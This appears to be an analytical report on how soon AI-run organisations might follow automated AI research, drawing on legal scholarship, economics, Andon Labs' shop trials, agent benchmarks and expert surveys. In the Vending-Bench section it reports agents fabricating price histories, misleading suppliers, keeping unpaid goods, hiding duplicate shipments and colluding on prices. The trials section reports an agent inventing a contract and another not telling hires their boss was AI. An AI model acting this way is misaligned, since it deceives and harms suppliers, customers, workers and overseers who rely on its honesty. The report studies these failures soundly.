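In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to remove even the owner, using an American limited liability company, which does not need a board. Someone founds the company, writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. The company, unlike the program, is a legal person, so it could own property and sign contracts on the program's instructions. Under the model law that many states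 have adopted, a company without members normally dissolves after 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule.

Matthew Scherer disputed that reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously and warned against it in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He feared that criminals would find such companies especially useful, since nobody can imprison a program, and that states would compete to register them. In 2021, Wyoming allowed software on a blockchain to manage certain limited liability companies, but required that the software be open to amendment, so people can usually still intervene.

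Customers and regulators may insist on a person even where company law does not. In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, such as the rejection of a loan. The LessWrong essay *Machine organizations* questions whether the preference for people will last, because machines could become better than people at earning trust, just as at managing investments. A bank's customers might come to prefer an AI that answers at once and explains its reasons. But legal responsibility would still require someone who can be punished.

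*Machine organizations* also uses an easier end point than Patel's, one that can be reached without robots. It would count OpenAI as a machine organisation if AI replaced Altman, the researchers and the sales staff, even if human technicians still looked after the data centres.

### Unwritten rules and unchecked mistakes

Offices depend on unwritten knowledge as much as Lee's chip factories do. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gives examples in *The Organizational AI Gap* (One Useful Thing, November 2026). Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and the same access as a colleague. It got a lot of work done, but when someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it shared the unfinished draft, which the poster's owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also took minor problems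 to senior people.

These mistakes would matter less in a company without human workers, because it would have no cliques and no employees to embarrass. Knowledge about outsiders would still matter. For example, a wholesaler's AI has to learn which supplier delivers on Monday after promising Friday, and perhaps only a retiring buyer knows. On Patel's account, once one copy of the AI learns this, every copy has that knowledge. If so, unwritten knowledge would delay the first automated firm in an industry much more than later ones.

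Mistakes are a more serious obstacle when nobody checks the work. Suppose an order passes through 100 steps, the AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single error spoils the order. Only about 37 percent of orders come out right. If someone checks each step and catches nine errors in ten, the figure rises to about 90 percent. An AI could do the checking, but a copy of the AI that made the mistake may misunderstand the same instruction in the same way. Trials in which agents run businesses by themselves are the most direct evidence on how serious this problem is.

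### When keeping some people is cheaper

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies will often save most by automating only part of a task, even when AI could do all of it, because the last improvements in accuracy cost far more than the first.

A simple example shows why. A company spends $1 million a year on people who inspect parts for defects. An AI that can handle 90 percent of the parts costs $10,000 a year, and each time the company halves the share left for people, the price of the AI triples:

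| Share left for people | Cost of AI | Cost of people | Total | Total if ten companies share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $101,000 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $53,000 |
| 2.5% | $90,000 | $25,000 | $115,000 | $34,000 |
| 1.25% | $270,000 | $12,500 | $282,500 | $39,500 |

A company that pays the full cost of the AI itself should stop at 5 percent. If ten companies share the cost, each should go on to 2.5 percent, but still not to zero.

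Li and colleagues applied a much more detailed version of this reasoning to 420 visual tasks. They estimated that individual firms could profitably automate work worth about 11 percent of the wages for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if the whole economy uses the same system. They expect partial automation to last for many tasks, even if AI gets cheaper.

Their measurements cover only computer vision systems that a developer must train separately for each task. Patel's AI workers learn many jobs, and the cost of training is spread over millions of copies, which is the situation most favourable to complete automation. An automated AI laboratory could also make the last few percent cheaper. The argument is therefore stronger for the AI systems of 2026 than for those that might exist after the first stage.

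British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* gives another reason to keep human workers, even if AI is excellent. Computing is limited, and companies will use it where it earns the most. Suppose that an hour of computing could replace a telephone operator who costs $25, or do $500 worth of work on designing a medicine. Drug companies will bid the price of computing well above $25, so the operator will keep her job until there is enough computing for both uses.

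### Decades of adoption, or new firms

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the broadest case for a long interval. It distinguishes between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which has its own speed limit. Laboratories can release a better model every few months, but people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

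The proposal's main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also required different skills and management. The change took about 40 years.

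They also warn against confusing the number of people who use AI with the amount of work it does. They cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they explained that a "normal" technology can still be important and unpredictable, as electricity was. Their 2026 essay on software engineering extends the argument to the field where AI is strongest. The absence of mass layoffs there is fair evidence about AI that still needs supervision, but it cannot show how companies would respond to an AI that was better than their staff at deciding what to build and checking the result.

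Automated organisations could spread without old companies changing, if new companies took their customers. The history of electricity offers some support. As the economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), expanding industries that were building new plants adopted the new layout first. A firm that starts with AI has no old departments to merge and no staff to retrain. Mollick has met executives at companies where two or three people now do work that used to take dozens, and cause bitter fights with the legal and marketing departments. Those people could avoid such fights by founding their own firm.

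New firms also need time to displace existing ones. If they start with 1 percent of a market and their share grows by half every year, they need almost ten years to reach 50 percent. If their share doubles every year, they need between five and six. Both periods are much shorter than 40 years but longer than the interval that the AI Futures Project expects between automated research and superintelligence.

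Patel's own argument also implies that established firms have an advantage. Once any company can copy skilled labour, he expects private data and industry-specific knowledge to be the valuable assets. General Motors could copy Tesla's engineers but not the data from millions of hours of driving that trained Tesla's software. An insurer with 50 years of claims records would have a similar lead over a start-up, unless AI could learn so well from little data that the records hardly mattered. Hospitals, banks and airlines also need licences. New firms without human workers are therefore most likely to succeed first in businesses such as translation or online advertising, where customers can switch quickly.

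### How far companies have got

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Its original question covered only the production of goods and services, and the share that said yes rose from under 4 percent in September 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025. The bureau then widened the question to every business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the wider question, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

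That is an increase of 6 percentage points a year. At the same pace, it would take about 11 more years for 90 percent of firms to use AI at all, and a bakery counts as a user if its owner drafts one advertisement with a chatbot. It may take less time, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start. Still, most American businesses had not used AI even in this limited way by the summer of 2026.

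Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because a company that adds agents to its old procedures is like a factory that replaces its engine and changes nothing else. The agents may also not be good enough yet, or competition may have forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. The survey results are consistent with all three explanations.

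Neither survey is designed to detect new firms that displace old ones. A three-person company that replaces a 60-person agency counts in the Census figures as one more firm using AI, and it is far too small for McKinsey's group of large firms. Such displacement would show up sooner in revenue per employee at young companies, particularly if they kept growing without hiring.

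## Trials in which AI agents ran shops and simulated companies

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has put AI in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café to test whether it can run a business. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, want to automate every part of an organisation and learn from the parts that fail, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

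People do the physical work in these businesses, so the trials concern the weaker end point, at which AI directs and people still do that work. The trials show how close particular AI models came to this end point, but not when AI will reach it. Their results can be compared with what AI was doing in the laboratories at about the same time.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling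 Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, most of all on tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others then wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

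Claudius repeated several of these mistakes, which a new human shopkeeper might make only once. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what caused this behaviour.

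The company wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But it thought that better instructions, better tools and more capable models could fix most of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". The next phase was a reasonable test of that prediction.

### New tools and an AI boss

By December 2025, the shop had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop rarely had a loss-making week by then.

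Claudius now had software to track customers and suppliers, a web browser for comparing prices, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could ask customers to pay before it placed an order. Anthropic also required it to research the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before answering, which led it to quote higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes.

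The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions had also changed and customers had grown tired of haggling. If the tools and instructions caused most of the improvement, companies could get more out of existing AI by organising it better, and adoption would be the main delay. If the newer models were the main cause, companies would have to wait for better ones.

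Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. Some nights the two agents spent hours sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence".

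Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised and shared many of its blind spots, as one would expect when an AI supervises a copy of itself. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase, since Claudius could not make payments itself. They also stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard, although it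 had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

The agents did much worse with customers who were still trying to trick them. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a vending machine in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke after the reporters talked the AI into giving away its entire stock. Most shops have kinder customers, but a company with a million customers will have some who look for such weaknesses and tell others what they find.

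The number of office machines still grew, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, all at AI companies or businesses close to them. By the end of 2025, the best models could run one at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account.

### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs then tried businesses with rent and staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, managed by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit.

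Luna made nearly all the decisions about the opening. It chose the stock, which included candles, games and books about AI, and designed the logo, although it struggled to draw the same smiley face twice. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people, but did not always tell applicants that their boss would be an AI. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) notes that the founders helped with the lease and the permits.

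The staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, people at the start-up also handle personnel matters, such as paying an employee whose shift Luna has cancelled. Luna is therefore a manager inside a human company that carries most of the legal risk.

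In August, the AI store manager Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but forgotten it, and that someone had to remind it of the rules first. An ordinary manager might have acted after the fifth late shift. Forgetting a policy is a different problem from not knowing what to do, and a timely reminder would solve it.

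Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself while the AI, Luna, went through a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its requests to look for something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

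After five months, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. An SFGate reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, and that people still had to approve its decisions. Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs separately, which would make the shop's real loss larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if Luna's balance had paid for everything, sales must have covered all but $2,500 of the other costs, including the staff and the AI. That conflicts with the reporter's account, in which sales did not cover the AI alone.

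The Stockholm café's agent is called Mona. In May, about two weeks into the experiment, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By September, technews reported, the café and the boutique were both still losing money, partly because of rent and wages. Andon Labs says both have become noticeably better run with each new model, and it expects them to make a profit eventually.

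Without a similar boutique under a human manager for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the loss in the first months was Luna's doing. Many new shops lose money at first, and a person selling candles at that rent might have lost just as much. The clerk's account is better evidence that the AI managed badly, because he describes doing work that Luna was supposed to do.

### Why early agents failed at Vending-Bench

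Because trials in real shops are slow, Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation that takes hours. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent looked for products online, emailed wholesalers, placed orders and set prices. It had to instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human helper, to fill the machine or collect the cash.

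An AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy. Each product has a usual price, a usual sales volume and an elasticity, which determines how much the number sold falls when the price rises. Suppose a drink that costs the agent $1 usually sells for $2, and raising the price by 10 percent reduces the number sold by 15 percent. At $2.20, revenue falls by 6.5 percent, but profit on the drinks rises by 2 percent because each sale earns $1.20 instead of $1. The weather, the day of the week and the variety of products also affect sales.

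The original score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours and without preparation, ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they tried. One attempt cannot confirm that, but it is easy to believe because the business is so simple.

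Most of the failures started when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the expected date in a supplier's email, although they might come later that day. It told its helper to restock the machine, the helper reported an error, and the agent tried to solve a problem that would have disappeared by the evening. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the $2 fee still being charged to its account to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded a refund within one second.

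Once the agents had misjudged their situation, they rarely reconsidered, and nobody was there to prompt them to check again. The results do not support a lack of memory as the explanation for their failures, although an agent could see only the most recent part of its own history and any notes it had made. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and when Backlund and Petersson gave a smaller model more memory, it did worse.

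### Later scores, and how agents earned them

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and scores only the money in the bank at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the complications that Andon Labs added, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent still begins with $500. The average results include some from models released in September 2026:

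| Model | Balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The first two figures come from Futurism and the others from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best model makes about a quarter of that, though no one is known to have earned the full amount.

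The best score nearly doubled in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Two more doublings at that pace would bring it to about $62,000 before the end of 2027. This extrapolation is crude, and newer models do not always do better (Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5). Still, the email to the FBI is no longer a good guide to how these agents perform. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports a spread of only about $1,000 around Astra's average, whereas the early models succeeded in some runs and failed completely in others.

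The agents made some of their money through conduct that would get a real company into trouble. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Claudius, by contrast, had lost money by being too obliging.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete at one location. In a July contest that Inc. Russia describes, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the organisers and demanded a penalty. Opus broke 11 agreements over six games and ignored customers who were owed refunds.

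Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in most countries, even if nobody keeps them. Unpaid suppliers sue, and cheated customers leave bad reviews. An agent's balance in the simulation therefore probably overstates what it could earn in a real business over several years. The models knew they were in a simulation, though, and might behave more honestly in a real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be an honest accountant. Petersson replies that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

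*AutoVend* (2026) lists several larger simulated businesses built by other researchers, including a supermarket, a shop that sells across borders, and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Each still covers only one kind of retail. *AutoVend* points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded, so some of the newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. This matters for forecasts because an agent that fails by forgetting deliveries needs a different remedy from one that sets bad prices.

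### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two other benchmarks cover a much wider range of work, but they test agents on one task at a time. TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simulated software firm with a code repository, shared files, a project planner and a chat system. An AI model simulates the agent's colleagues. The agent gets one of 175 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting between people with different calendars, checking an expense claim or fixing a bug, and often has to ask a colleague for missing information.

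Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. An agent that finishes the task scores 1. Otherwise, its score is half the share of points it earned, so an agent that earns three out of four points scores 0.375. The rule gives some credit for progress but keeps most of it for finished work, which is sensible because someone still has to fix an expense report that is three quarters right.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and completed 24 percent of the tasks. Its results varied greatly between departments:

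| Kind of work | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 10 |
| Software engineering | 69 | 21 |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 |
| Administration | 15 | 0 |

The agent was better at programming than at filing documents, although people usually find programming harder. Developers have trained models heavily on code, while an administrative task may require an agent to navigate an awkward web page or read a scanned form. In one error, an agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the share of completed tasks to 30 percent.

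The Remote Labor Index, from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, data dashboards and video games, and took the freelancers almost 29 hours each on average. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

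Manus, the best agent at launch, passed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 later passed nine. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. The agents did best at audio editing, simple images, written reports and charts made with code. They did worse when they had to look at or listen to their own work and improve it, as animators and architects constantly do.

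Scores on the two benchmarks differ so much partly because the tasks differ in length. Many tasks in TheAgentCompany would take a person an hour or less, while a freelance project can take a week and has to be good enough to sell. A company's work includes both kinds, so neither percentage measures the share of an organisation that AI could run.

These scores are also old. Anthropic has released at least five Opus models since Opus 4.5, and some of the agents' faults, such as trouble with pop-up windows, are of a kind that developers usually fix quickly. The differences between kinds of work are likely to last longer than the scores. If agents remain better at coding than at finance, administration and design, a software laboratory will be easier to automate than a shipping company's accounts department, which would lengthen the interval between automated research and automated organisations.

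### What a shop leaves out

A vending machine business has a few dozen products and one decision-maker, whereas an organisation of 500 people has departments that want different things. For example, the sales team might promise a delivery in March that the factory cannot manage before May, while the finance director refuses to pay for overtime. Somebody has to settle the dispute, and who feels they lost will affect the next one. Neither TheAgentCompany nor the Remote Labor Index tests this kind of work, because each task ends before its results affect anyone else.

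The partnership between Claudius and Seymour Cash was the closest these trials came to coordination, and it went badly. The trial was small and the models are old, so it is weak evidence about what a thousand agents could do in 2027. But it is a reason to doubt that AI competent at separate jobs will automatically be competent at running them together, an assumption behind much of the theoretical case for automated firms.

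Legal questions have come up in the trials mainly by accident, as with the onions. Andon Labs dealt with Luna's permits, employs its staff and guarantees their wages. This was responsible, since nobody should lose a month's pay to an experiment, but it means the trials have hardly tested whether an AI could handle an employment claim, a tax inspection or a lawsuit without a human-run company behind it.

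Together with the laboratories' figures, these results give some support to the view that automated research will come before automated organisations. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, while Luna, also a Claude model, could not run a boutique at a profit. The comparison favours research, because Anthropic's researchers were there to choose the goals and catch mistakes, and the boutique may have had a hopeless location for what it sold. It also doesn't show how long automated organisations will lag behind, and the lag could be short. Claudius went from selling cubes at a loss to mostly profitable weeks in well under a year, with no training specifically for shopkeeping.

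### What a better trial would measure

Better evidence may come from Pion, the software behind Andon Labs' real businesses. The company opened it to outsiders in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. Owners can hand a business to agents that have access to email, a telephone, a browser and a bank account. Andon Labs hopes to learn from many more kinds of business than it could try alone. However, owners may publicise the agents that made money and quietly switch off the others, so the results would be useful only if Andon Labs reported on every business that joined.

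Such a trial would have to last long enough for rare disasters to happen. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake once a year on average, at random times. A one-month trial would miss it 92 percent of the time, a three-month trial 78 percent of the time, and a one-year trial 37 percent of the time. Running 20 similar shops for six months would reveal more than running one for two years, and would show whether the agents all make the same mistake.

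The accounts would have to include every cost, whoever paid it: rent, wages, stock, computing, legal advice and the time of the people who set up the agent. They would also have to be compared with those of similar businesses run by people, because a florist that loses $2,000 a month under an AI might be a success if nearby florists with human managers lose $4,000.

Human help is harder to record, because it comes in small amounts. The trial should record how many hours people spend helping and what they do, since a clerk who ignores a pointless instruction and a lawyer who spends two days on a contract would each count as one intervention. A shop that earns $3,000 a month before supervision costs makes no profit if people spend 60 hours a month supervising it at $50 an hour. For full organisational automation, the hours would have to fall to zero, including those of the person who decides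 whether to keep the business open. A trial could also record physical help separately from help with decisions, since robots might replace the first, while replacing the second depends on better models.

Finally, the trial would need surprises that its designers had not prepared the agent for, such as a burst pipe, a blocked bank card or a supplier's bankruptcy. The useful measures are how long the business takes to recover and whether a person has to step in. In the first Vending-Bench, one company failed because a parcel arrived in the afternoon instead of the morning.

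## What surveys of experts and forecasters say about the gap

Andon Labs' trials show how well particular agents ran particular shops, but not when AI will be able to run most organisations. Researchers have tried to date such distant events by surveying large numbers of experts. None of the best-known surveys includes a question about how long automated organisations will take to follow automated AI research, so readers have to estimate the interval from answers about other events. The result depends heavily on which events they choose and on how the questions are worded.

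### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. Two of the questions ask when AI will be able to do everything people do for a living:

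- High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines without human help can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and told participants to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They therefore concern what machines could do, including physical work. Neither question mentions organisations, but machines that could do every occupation could do every job in a company, including management and cleaning.

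The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and of machines that can do every occupation by 2116. A large difference has appeared in every wave of the survey:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

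The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey wave that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, and the gap between them has nearly halved.

A difference of 69 years is hard to justify by capability alone. A plumber, for example, finds the leak, replaces the pipe, reassures the customer and writes the bill. A machine that does each of these better and more cheaply can do the plumber's job, unless combining them takes a further skill, which would itself seem to be a task. Grace and colleagues call the difference surprising for this reason and say they do not know what causes it.

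The answers to another of their questions make the gap look even stranger. They asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. So if machines could do every task by 2047, AI would probably be vastly better than people at every profession by 2077. Yet participants gave only even odds that AI would be merely better than people at every occupation by 2116, 39 years later. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses these results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

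### What the wording can explain

The contradiction is partly between different people's answers. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so hardly anyone had to notice or defend the large gap between the two dates.

The instructions also differed, since only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose a participant sees a 30 percent chance that a war or a ban will end AI progress for good. She ignores that possibility if asked about tasks, but may include it if asked about occupations. If she includes it, her 50 percent date becomes the year by which AI would have a 71 percent chance of automating those occupations without such a disruption. If she is very unsure about the timing, that could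 be decades later than the date she would give if she ignored the risk.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before participants estimated when all human occupations would become automatable, they gave dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured a midwife at a difficult birth will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The later date may then be the more carefully considered one, because people who were asked about tasks could easily have forgotten the hardest cases.

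AI Impacts has measured how much the format of a question can affect forecasts. It asked half of the participants how likely an event was by each of several given years, and the other half in which year the event would reach each of several given probabilities. The format should make no difference, but in 2023 participants who were given years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice the 17 years forecast by those who were given probabilities. The combined forecasts were 24 years for automating every task and 93 years for automating every occupation, a ratio of almost four, so two effects that each doubled the forecast would be enough to produce the whole difference.

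The date of 2116 also depends on how the answers were analysed. Participants who were asked for probabilities by given years were usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. Answers of 7, 13 and 30 percent would produce a curve that reaches 50 percent after about 97 years, although the participant was never asked about a date that far away. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The forecast for every task is less affected because 24 years lies within the range that participants considered.

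The forecasts are much closer together at the 10 percent level, where participants gave 2027 for machines that can do every task and 2037 for machines that can do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap therefore comes from the later parts of the curves, where participants were least certain and the fitting method matters most.

### Adoption and inattention

The 2116 date may include some time for adoption, which can take a company decades, but nobody can say how much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's instructions. If researchers who study these forecasts can read the question that way, busy participants could have too, because the phrase "full automation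 of labour" suggests that machines have actually replaced workers.

Inattention is another plausible explanation. Only 7.6 percent of the participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Careless guessing would explain widely scattered answers, but not a difference in the same direction in four surveys. Inattention more likely strengthens the other effects, because people without a settled opinion are more influenced by the question.

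Wording is the best-supported explanation for the gap, since AI Impacts has shown that question format alone can double the forecast wait. Some participants may also believe that a job is much harder to automate than its tasks. AI agents have done far better on short office tasks than on whole freelance projects, so a participant who took "task" to mean an hour's work would have good reason to forecast a later date for whole occupations. To separate these explanations, AI Impacts could ask the same people both questions in random order, with the same assumptions and without the list of occupations. Until someone does that, it would be a mistake to treat 69 years, or the newer 56, as a forecast of how long organisations will take to catch up with AI.

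### When AI could replace AI researchers

The question about the occupation of AI researcher comes closest to the first stage. The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper shows the answer only as a point on a chart of late milestones, which extends to 2150 and also includes surgeon and full automation of labour. Truck driver and retail salesperson are on a separate chart of milestones expected by about the mid-2030s.

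In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople and truck drivers before they could replace AI researchers. This supports the order that Erdil and Barnett predict, at least for some jobs. But the researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work because they know its complications better than those of other jobs. Their forecasts also moved away from this order between 2016 and 2023, as the date for AI researchers moved earlier and the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later.

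The 774 people who answered this set of questions gave dates for both the automation of AI research and the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts has published their anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate a gap for each participant, which avoids the error of subtracting one group's median from another's. A consistent participant could not give a negative gap, since AI researcher is one of the occupations that must become automatable. A long gap would need careful interpretation, because the date for the last occupation would still have all the problems of the 2116 forecast.

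The newest wave, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the participants had answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

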